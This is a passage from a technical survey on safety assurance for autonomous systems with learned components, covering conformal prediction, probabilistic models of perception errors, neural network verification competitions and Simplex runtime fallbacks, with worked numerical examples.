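Conformal prediction avoids the misuse of the average. It adds a margin to each prediction and limits the probability that the next error exceeds the margin. Engineers first set aside some cases that the predictor did not learn from, and record its errors on them. Suppose that ten such errors in predicted packet loss, in percentage points and in order of size, are

0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 and 4.6.

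Now the predictor estimates a packet loss of 7 per cent for a new option. If the new case comes from the same source as the other ten, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, so it is the largest with probability 1/11. The true packet loss therefore lies within 4.6 points of the prediction, between 2.4 and 11.6 per cent, with a probability of at least 10/11 (about 91 per cent). With a margin of 3.1 points, the probability would be at least 9/11 (about 82 per cent).

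The argument needs no VC dimension and works for any predictor, including a very large neural network. A poor predictor gets a wide margin. The eleven cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, but they do not have to be independent.

The promised 91 per cent is called coverage, and it is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the ten cases. For a particular set of ten, the true coverage may be lower. It is below 80 per cent if all ten errors fall among the smallest 80 per cent of possible errors, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. More calibration cases make such a shortfall less likely. They are also necessary for higher coverage, since n cases cannot guarantee a risk below 1/(n + 1). The one-in-a-billion risk that aircraft certifiers often want would require about a billion calibration cases.

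Coverage is also an average over different kinds of case. Suppose a filter keeps every option whose predicted packet loss is at most 14.6 per cent, which is the 10 per cent limit plus a margin of 4.6 points. It discards an acceptable option only if the prediction is more than 4.6 points too high, so on average at most one option in eleven is both acceptable and discarded. But if only 5 per cent of the options are acceptable, the filter could discard them all without violating the guarantee. Picking the lowest of 4,096 predictions causes a similar problem, because the lowest prediction, like the verifier's lowest estimate, tends to be too low.

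One remedy is to calculate separate margins for different conditions, such as low and high interference. Each margin has its own coverage guarantee but needs its own calibration cases, at least nine for 90 per cent coverage. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines such state-dependent margins with formal verification of the whole system.

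### Coverage when conditions change

Distribution shift breaks the argument, because the new case no longer comes from the same source as the calibration cases. If a new Wi-Fi router doubled all the errors, three of the ten errors in the example would exceed the old margin of 4.6. The predictor would then miss in about 30 per cent of cases, but the calculation would still give 9 per cent.

Adaptive versions adjust the margin during operation. In Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès's 2021 method, the system keeps a working miss rate, which might start at the target of 0.1. After each prediction, it counts a miss as 1 or a hit as 0, subtracts that number from 0.1, multiplies the result by a small step size, and adds the product to the working rate. With a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 0.045 and widens the next margin, while a hit raises the rate by 0.005 and narrows the margin slightly.

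If the working rate falls below zero, the system predicts the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent, which can't miss. The rate therefore never falls below −0.045, so T predictions can produce at most 0.1T + (0.1 + 0.045)/0.05, or 0.1T + 2.9, misses. In 230 cycles, that means at most 25 misses, whatever happens to the network.

This guarantee needs no assumption about how conditions change, but it has weaknesses. It covers only the long-run share of misses, so many may occur just after a change, when a wrong prediction is most likely to do harm. The system can also meet the guarantee with ranges too wide to be useful, and it has to learn the true value after every prediction. DeltaIoT can measure the packet loss of the configuration it adopts, but no one labels a vehicle's camera images while it is in traffic.

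### Error rates inside a model of the whole system

Neither approach shows how a prediction error affects the system. A misread image may be harmless if the system reads the next one correctly, or it may lead to an accident. Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for learning components, and propose extending statistical guarantees from the component to the whole system. One way to do this is to use a classifier's measured error rates as probabilities in a Markov model.

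Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points (its heading). The team compared TaxiNet's estimates with the true values for 11,108 images. The rates for heading were as follows.

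| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the position. The two tables replace the camera and the network in the model, so the model stays small however large the network is. Ordinary rules describe the controller and the aircraft's movement.

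A reader can work out the first two steps by hand from the published model. If the aircraft is on the centre line and points straight ahead, the controller correctly goes straight with a probability of only 0.61. With probability 0.27 it steers right, usually because TaxiNet has read the heading as left. The aircraft then points right, and with probability 0.037 another misreading makes the controller steer right again, which takes the heading past the permitted 35 degrees. This sequence has probability 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. The same sequence to the left is far less likely, because TaxiNet rarely misreads a left heading. PRISM can do this calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

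Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime check, based on patterns in the network's neurons that tend to accompany large errors. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and on those the heading was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent overall. If an image fails, the system takes another, and stops after a set number of failures in a row. The check lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

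### Where the measured rates can mislead

The model assumes that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images, and it draws a new reading at random at each step, whereas real errors tend to persist. If 18 per cent of images fail the check independently, the probability of three failures in a row is about 0.6 per cent. If the cause is fog, the second and third images will probably fail too, and the probability of three failures in a row could be close to 18 per cent.

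In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of an error, such as straying too far from the centre line, over 40 steps, assuming a probability of at least 0.9 that the aircraft started centred and straight.

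| Light | Worst-case error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Error rates from all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. It would be right only if the light changed at random from one step to the next.

Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the risk in each period is at most ε under every condition, and each period leaves the aircraft in a position where this limit still applies, the risk over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound grows quickly, reaching about 39 per cent after 50 periods when ε is 1 per cent. It covers only the conditions for which the engineers have collected images.

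Small samples are another source of error. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as a right heading, so this mistake has a probability of zero in the model. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system but left out the transitions they had never observed. The calculation could not get past four steps in two hours.

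*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an interval for each error rate in the model. The intervals also allow for differences within a single state of the model. For example, a model might treat all distances from 10 to 20 metres as one state, even though a detector finds 99 per cent of obstacles at 10 metres and only 90 per cent at 20. An average of about 95 per cent would overstate the detection rate at 20 metres.

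Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their model does not overstate the safety of the real system. They tested the method on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, where their models gave conservative estimates of safety but simpler models did not. The proof requires test data that represent the conditions of use.

### Controllers that allow for the classifier's mistakes

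The same error rates can help engineers design a better controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents the DeepDECS method and applies it to a simulated robot that travels between waypoints. In the model, another moving agent is nearby 80 per cent of the time, and the robot is on course to hit it in a quarter of those cases. A neural network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller then either proceeds or waits five seconds and looks again. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing without a collision.

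Calinescu and colleagues tested the network on 49,000 cases and recorded whether each prediction passed a runtime check, such as having a calibrated confidence of at least 80 per cent. From their counts, a "clear" prediction is wrong about 1.8 per cent of the time if it passes this check and 9.6 per cent of the time if it fails. A controller can use that difference, and the table shows the results of three simple rules, calculated from the published rates.

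| Rule | Probability of a collision | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 20% | 0 seconds |
| Proceed if the network predicts "clear" | 2.8% | 2.3 seconds |
| Proceed if it predicts "clear" and passes the check | 1.2% | 4.0 seconds |

Under all three rules, the robot also proceeds if no other agent is nearby. The last two rules meet the requirement, and the choice between them depends on how much a delay matters. DeepDECS searches a much larger set of rules, each of which sets the probability that the robot waits after each combination of prediction and check result. PRISM calculates the results of each rule, and DeepDECS keeps the rules that meet the requirement and offer the best trade-offs between safety and time. Adding a second check, which tests whether small changes to the input leave the prediction unchanged, improved the trade-offs further. When controllers were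 designed as if the network were always right, the actual results differed from the calculated ones.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that an additional check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. The proof assumes that the error rates are exact. In practice, they are estimated from test data, which each check divides into smaller groups. The most dangerous outcome for the last rule, a missed collision course that passes the check, occurred in only 180 of the 49,000 cases, and another check would divide those 180 further.

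DeepDECS also assumes that the network stays the same after deployment. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to networks that change. After an update, the system measures the new network's error rates, puts them into the model and uses PRISM to find a new controller during operation.

The new guarantee needs labelled cases from the new conditions, and these can be hard to collect. When the robot waits, it may never learn whether it would have collided, so the labelled cases it collects itself come mostly from times when it predicted that the way was clear and proceeded.

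## Can a neural network be proved safe, and proved again after every update?

TaxiNet's error rates measure how often the network misreads an image, but they don't rule out any particular mistake. Neural network verification checks whether the network's output lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs for every input in a set X. Testing can't prove that it does if X is infinite. A verifier returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property is violated (with a counterexample, an input that violates it), or unknown, usually because time ran out.

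### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a delivery robot computes its speed y from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its engineers want to prove that the speed is never negative, so that the robot never reverses. The network has two hidden units. Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

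h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁

Interval bound propagation carries a range through each step. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The speed is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, meaning that no output can fall outside them, but they don't prove the property. The lower bound is loose because the method treats the ranges of h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. The unit h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and then h₂ is 1 rather than 0.

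Linear bounds keep part of the relationship. The unit h₁ never exceeds (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

which is never below −0.5. This is closer, but still negative.

Splitting the first unit into its two cases completes the proof. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and the speed is 2x₂. Otherwise h₁ = 0 and the speed is x₁ + x₂. Neither speed can be negative. The second unit needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) call such a unit stable in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. A unit is unstable if its input range extends to both sides of zero.

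### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A network with n unstable units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every ReLU network unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause combines three conditions, for example "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the example clause fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network's first output adds up one such unit per clause, so it is zero exactly when every clause holds. A second output excludes fractional inputs by adding up x −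 max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether both outputs can be zero therefore solves the puzzle.

This result concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are easier because most of their units are stable on the inputs in question. Branch-and-bound tools exploit this. They first compute quick bounds for the whole problem. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split an unstable unit or an input range into two, bound each part, discard the parts that satisfy the property, and split the rest again. Many also search directly for a counterexample, since finding one ends the verification.

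### From Reluplex to the yearly competition

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It let a unit temporarily violate the ReLU rule, tried to repair the violation, and split the unit into cases only if repairs kept failing. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. In the original tests, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

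ACAS Xu is now one of the easier problems in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. An instance is one property of one network, and a tool solves it by proving that the property holds or showing that it fails. The properties held in 139 instances and failed in the other 47.

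The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds. It adjusts the slopes of these bounds to tighten them and takes account of earlier splits. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95 per cent, but 1,080 of these came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Without that benchmark, the share is 92 per cent. The table shows its results on selected problems from both tracks.

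| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
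| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its instances allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are small, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The shares also aren't directly comparable, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude instances that a simple method could prove.

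### Verifiers that give wrong answers

A verifier is also a program and may have bugs. Every instance in one 2025 benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the 50 instances, and another tool, CORA, reported proofs for 18. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50.

The organisers scored the competition under two rules. NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for these false proofs under the stricter rule for accepting counterexamples, but the proofs counted as errors under the other rule, which tolerated deviations of one millionth. Under the tolerant rule, SobolBox, which samples inputs and is not claimed to be sound, had 437 wrong or unsupported answers. CORA had 20, NNV 19, NeuralSAT 17, PyRAT 2 and α,β-CROWN none. All 19 of NNV's errors were on CIFAR-100, where it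 had reported 190 proofs. They probably occurred because NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Rounding causes some of the disagreements. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. A proof with a very small margin may therefore not hold for the deployed network.

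*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes stricter checks on counterexamples, whose inputs must now satisfy the specification exactly. If a counterexample's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the organisers can't use that counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof. The competition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, with an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. α,β-CROWN won again, and second place went to vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

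Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, and a wrong proof is more dangerous than a wrong counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues therefore propose, as a long-term goal, that tools output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proving a controller and its plant together

Proving that a vehicle won't crash requires more than a bound on its neural network controller's output, because the outcome also depends on how the vehicle responds and what the controller does next. Closed-loop reachability analysis covers both. It starts with a set of possible initial states and bounds the controller's commands over that set. It then computes every state the vehicle could reach under those commands before the controller acts again, and repeats the process from this new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle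 is safe for the period covered.

The errors can grow from step to step. Suppose a robot's distance from its path is x, and at each step the controller changes it by u = −0.5x, so the distance halves. From a starting range of −1 to 1, the true range after ten steps is about −0.001 to 0.001. An analysis using only intervals computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, adds this to the range of x, and gets −1.5 to 1.5 after one step. After ten steps its range is about −58 to 58. This range is sound but useless, because the analysis doesn't account for u always opposing x.

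Better tools keep the relationship in a form such as u = −0.5x ± e, where e bounds how far the network departs from a straight line. With e = 0.1, the range shrinks to ±0.6 after one step, ±0.4 after two, and eventually close to ±0.2. But e usually grows with the set, because more units become unstable over a wider range of inputs, so once the set starts to widen, the bounds may loosen faster and faster. Dividing the initial set into smaller boxes helps, but each box needs its own analysis, and the number of boxes multiplies with each state variable that the engineers divide.

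*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such problems. None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons. The table gives the computing times for five cases.

| System and period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | 33 seconds | 58 minutes | not proved |
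| Robot navigation, ordinary training, 6 seconds | 6.9 minutes | 2.2 minutes | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 22 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | not proved | no result | not proved |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes. The navigation results show that training can greatly affect verification time. CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one.

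In the docking problem, simulated trajectories looked stable, but the set CORA computed "explodes over time". JuliaReach proved the property only when the range of initial speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety limit, which makes the permitted speed depend on the distance.

Frequent control steps can also make an analysis looser. In another problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten seconds analysed contain 500 control steps. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four initial ranges to 40 per cent of its original size, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set.

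The fourth tool, immrax, analyses a controller that acts continuously rather than at intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the required property, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be right, because they concern different models.

These proofs cover only a limited period. The cruise-control proof shows that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. If all the states the system can reach by the end of the period lie inside the set of starting states, the same proof applies again and the guarantee has no time limit. Engineers can also verify a Lyapunov function or a similar certificate for every state in a region. In the 2025 VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances of this kind for a simplified quadrotor, proving 68 and refuting 12. The benchmark models the quadrotor's dynamics with a small neural network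 trained to approximate the physical equations, so the result depends on how accurate that approximation is.

### What an update does to a proof

Online learning can break a proved property, as it did for the predictor whose weight rose from 2 to 2.1. In the robot's speed network, raising the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.05 breaks the property, because the speed becomes −0.05 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Lowering the weight to 0.95 would preserve the property, but the old proof would not show this.

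The simplest approach is to verify every new version from scratch while the old one keeps running, and to switch only if the new one passes. The verifier then has the time between updates to finish the proof, rather than the time between control steps. If it finds a violation or runs out of time, the system keeps the old version. Safety therefore doesn't depend on a fast answer, as long as the old version's proof still applies to current conditions. The drawback is that the system adapts late or not at all.

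DeltaIoT's predictor updates once per 570-second cycle, which leaves time for at least four successive proofs, even if each takes the ACAS Xu limit of 116 seconds. A cruise controller like the one in the ARCH competition could update every minute, since its closed-loop proof takes about three seconds or less. A proof for the quadrotor would take half a minute with CORA and about an hour with CROWN-Reach. The F-15 failure simulations produced 20 data frames per second, so updating a network in flight on every frame would leave only 0.05 seconds for each proof. α,β-CROWN took about six seconds to start in the 2025 competition, though keeping the program running could avoid most of that delay.

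### Reusing earlier proofs

After a small update, much of the earlier work may still be useful. In the robot's network, the earlier verification found that splitting the first unit is enough. A verifier can try the same split on the new weights and recompute only the bounds. If the bounds are no longer conclusive, it splits further. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) names IVAN as a tool that reuses successful splits across related networks, and FANC as one that transfers bounds between approximate versions of a network.

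The paper's own method reuses conflicts, which are combinations of cases the verifier has already ruled out, to answer new questions about an unchanged network. For example, if no input between 0 and 1 can violate a property in a given combination of cases, no input between 0.2 and 0.8 can either. An update changes the network, so a stored conflict may no longer be true. A verifier can still use the conflict as a hint about where to look, but has to prove it again.

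Das and colleagues study another kind of reuse, in which the verifier stores a box of values at an intermediate layer and proves that every point in the box leads to an acceptable output. If the values for a later question fall inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Their formula for the time saved shows when this speeds up verification. Suppose a network has seven layers that each take the same time to verify, the box comes after the second, and 60 per cent of questions fall inside it. The method saves 0.6 × 5/7, or 43 per cent, of the work. If creating and checking boxes adds 5 per cent, verification becomes about 1.6 times as fast. If only 5 per cent of questions fall inside, the method saves less than 4 per cent of the work, which is less than the 5 per cent it adds, so verification slows down.

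In the experiments, the share of questions that fell inside a box varied widely with the network, the data and the training method. One reason is that different questions make different units unstable, so a box that covers them all may be too wide to prove anything. An improved method, FastCert, chooses where to place boxes and leaves out those that are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of using boxes.

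The same reasoning partly applies to updates, although these experiments did not involve any. A stored box depends only on the layers after it, so it stays valid if an update changes only earlier layers, but an update to a later layer invalidates it. Reuse is therefore not guaranteed to save time, and a system with a fixed deadline has to plan for a full verification or for keeping the old version.

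### Proving a region of weights in advance

Engineers can avoid repeating the proof after each update by treating the weights as uncertain from the start and proving the property for all weights within stated limits. During learning, the program moves any weight that leaves these limits back to the nearest permitted value, so the guarantee covers every version the system can reach, whether the weights come from gradient descent or a genetic algorithm.

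In the robot's network, the speed is never negative as long as the weight on h₁ is at most 1 and the other weights stay fixed. If all six weights can change, the network needs some margin. Suppose the weight on h₁ starts at 0.8 and every weight may move by up to δ. The worst case is again x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the speed can be as low as

(1 − δ)² − (0.8 + δ)(1 + δ) = 0.2 − 3.8δ.

This stays at or above zero if δ is at most about 0.052, so the engineers can let all six weights change by up to 0.05 in either direction without another proof.

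After each update, the program only has to compare each weight with its limits. For a network the size of ACAS Xu's, that means about 13,000 comparisons, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a millisecond. This would be fast enough even for the F-15's 0.05-second frames.

The proof is difficult because a verifier for ACAS Xu, which normally handles five uncertain inputs, would have to handle 13,000 more quantities if the weights were also uncertain. Many of these quantities multiply one another, so the verifier's bounds soon become loose, and the limits it can prove may be too narrow for useful learning. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of NNV can analyse perturbed weights, but the competition's standard tasks keep the weights fixed, so the competition's results don't show how wide such limits could be for a practical network.

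Freezing the hidden layers makes the problem easier. For any one input, the speed is then a linear function of the two output weights. If two choices of output weights both keep the speed non-negative for every input, any weighted average of them does too. A system can therefore move between verified output layers without a new proof, as long as the acceptable outputs form a single range or another convex set. However, the network can't learn new features while its hidden layers are frozen.

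| Method | Work after an update | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Verify from scratch | A complete proof, often seconds to minutes | May run out of time |
| Reuse earlier work | New bounds, and sometimes new splits | No guaranteed saving |
| Stay within proved limits | One comparison per weight | Limits may be too narrow for useful learning |

If the best weights lie outside the limits, engineers can combine the methods by letting the system keep learning within the current limits while a verifier tries to prove the property for a new region around weights near the edge. All three methods keep the property fixed, so none of them helps if changing conditions require a different one.

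### Robust is not the same as right

ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write a property about a slow, distant aircraft directly. Image classifiers lack such specifications, so most proofs about them concern local robustness, which usually means that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel value in a given image changes by more than a small amount ε.

A proof of robustness doesn't show that the network's answer is right, since a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust. The two vision transformers in the 2025 competition classified only about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but tools proved many robustness properties about them. Each property also covers only very small changes to an image. In that benchmark, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A photograph of the same scene taken a moment later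 would normally differ by more than that in many pixels, so the proof would not apply to it.

Some benchmarks describe changes in the world instead. In MetaRoom, a camera in a room moves or turns slightly, and the network must still recognise the object in view. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the generator takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers that stand for variations in the surroundings, and produces a picture from which the network computes a steering command. The property can then refer to the aircraft's position. Six tools solved all 60 instances, but a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a wet taxiway at dusk if the generator never produces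 one.

Bensalem and colleagues add that robustness methods could handle either few neurons or few changing inputs. The competition results since then show considerable progress on network size, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability and the limited range of properties that engineers can express as open challenges. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a verified property gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. For the delivery robot, that would mean showing that the proof covers the pixel changes its camera will record, and that a correct detection leaves enough time to brake.

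## Can a trusted fallback make an unverified component safe?

Runtime assurance surrounds an unverified learning component with trusted parts that check its commands during operation and can override them. NASA's F-15 team used this approach by letting a conventional controller take over from the neural network. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, supports the approach with a proof of safety.

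### How Simplex works

Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified, and it can be anything that proposes commands, such as a neural network or a genetic algorithm. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify and keeps the system safe, but it usually performs worse. The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and either passes it on or gives control to the baseline controller. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

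The baseline controller must take over while it can still keep the system safe. The states from which it can do so form the recoverable region, which contains no unsafe states and which the system never leaves under the baseline controller. A state can be safe without being recoverable. For example, a car one metre from a wall at 50 kilometres per hour has not crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. The decision module therefore switches to the baseline controller as soon as a proposed command would take the system out of the recoverable region. This is called forward switching, and returning control to the advanced controller later is called reverse switching. In the original design, someone had to re-enable the advanced controller by hand.

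The F-15's first check lacked such a region and disconnected the network too late to keep the aircraft within the pilots' limits.

### A braking rover

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, simulate a small rover that drives to a target among fixed obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, and it brakes at a = 1.6 metres per second squared. The baseline controller first brakes as hard as it can, which stops the rover from speed v within v²/2a, or 20 centimetres at top speed. The rover must stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle, and the engineers add 1 centimetre because an obstacle may stick out between two sensor beams. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest sensor reading is at least 41 centimetres.

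The decision module acts once every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the rover can travel 8 centimetres. At a reading of 45 centimetres, the rover is still in the recoverable region. After one more period at top speed, the reading is 37 centimetres, and full braking then stops the rover at 17 centimetres, which is too close. The module must therefore check the next state rather than the present one, and reject a command to hold top speed at any reading below 49 centimetres.

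| Speed (metres per second) | Stopping distance | Edge of the recoverable region | Smallest reading at which the rover may hold its speed | The same with a one-second control period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 cm | 26 cm | 30 cm | 66 cm |
| 0.6 | 11 cm | 32 cm | 38 cm | 92 cm |
| 0.8 | 20 cm | 41 cm | 49 cm | 121 cm |

The answer also depends on the command. At 0.4 metres per second and a reading of 33 centimetres, the rover is allowed to hold its speed but not to accelerate fully, because full acceleration requires a reading of about 36 centimetres.

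If the module's answer arrives a whole period late, the rover needs another 8 centimetres. The safety proof therefore needs a limit on how long any single check can take, not just a good average.

Simulating one step works when the model predicts a single next state. If the model is uncertain, the module must either compute every state the system could reach in one period, or shrink the recoverable region in advance by the largest change possible in one period and switch whenever the system leaves the smaller region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) applies the second method to groups of robots. Each pair of robots divides its shared safety limit equally, so each robot can respect its half without negotiating.

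### The proof by induction

The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts in the recoverable region. Suppose it is still there at some step. The decision module accepts the advanced controller's command only after checking that the next state is also in the region. If the module rejects the command, the baseline controller acts, and it never takes the system out of the region. The system therefore stays in the region at every step, and the region contains no unsafe states.

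The proof assumes nothing about how the advanced controller chooses its commands. A neural network can change its weights every second, and an evolutionary search can return something absurd, without affecting the proof. The proof does have other premises:

- The system starts in the recoverable region.
- Engineers have proved that the baseline controller keeps it there.
- The model predicts the next state correctly, or sets correct limits on it.
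- The sensors give the true state.
- The decision module and the baseline controller work correctly and on time.
- The advanced controller has no other route to the motors.

The rover model also requires obstacles to stay still. If an obstacle is a dog, the stopping distance is still correct, but the dog may walk into the gap between itself and the rover.

### Retraining the learner while the fallback drives

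Returning control too early can make the system alternate rapidly between the two controllers. The rover's module returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, which rules out another forward switch for at least four periods. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, instead require the baseline controller to stay in charge for a minimum time, because switching too often can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable alone.

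Phan and colleagues retrain the advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller drives the rover. At each step the network still proposes a command, but the rover does not carry it out. The command is simulated instead, and the learning algorithm applies a large penalty if the resulting state is unrecoverable.

The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the baseline controller had to take over in 456 of the runs. This produced about 71,000 retraining updates. In tests without any fallback from 1,000 starting positions, the network proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before retraining and 8 afterwards. It reached the target in 865 runs before retraining and 970 afterwards. Continuing the initial training with three million more samples helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations in which the network had failed.

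Penalising bad proposals was essential in an experiment by Phan and colleagues, who trained controllers for a simulated pendulum with two learning algorithms, each in two ways. In one version, the program replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the learner on the safe one. In the other, it trained the learner on the unrecoverable action, with a penalty. The learners trained only on corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalised learners proposed none. A learner trained only on corrected actions probably never learns that its own proposals were bad, so a fallback that corrects actions without penalising the learner can leave the system dependent on the fallback.

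Even after such results, the guarantee still comes from the fallback, and retraining only reduces how often the system needs it.

### Checking plans instead of proving the fallback

A fallback that brakes a rover is easy to verify, but a good fallback for a group of aircraft may itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof about the baseline (fallback) controller with a check during operation.

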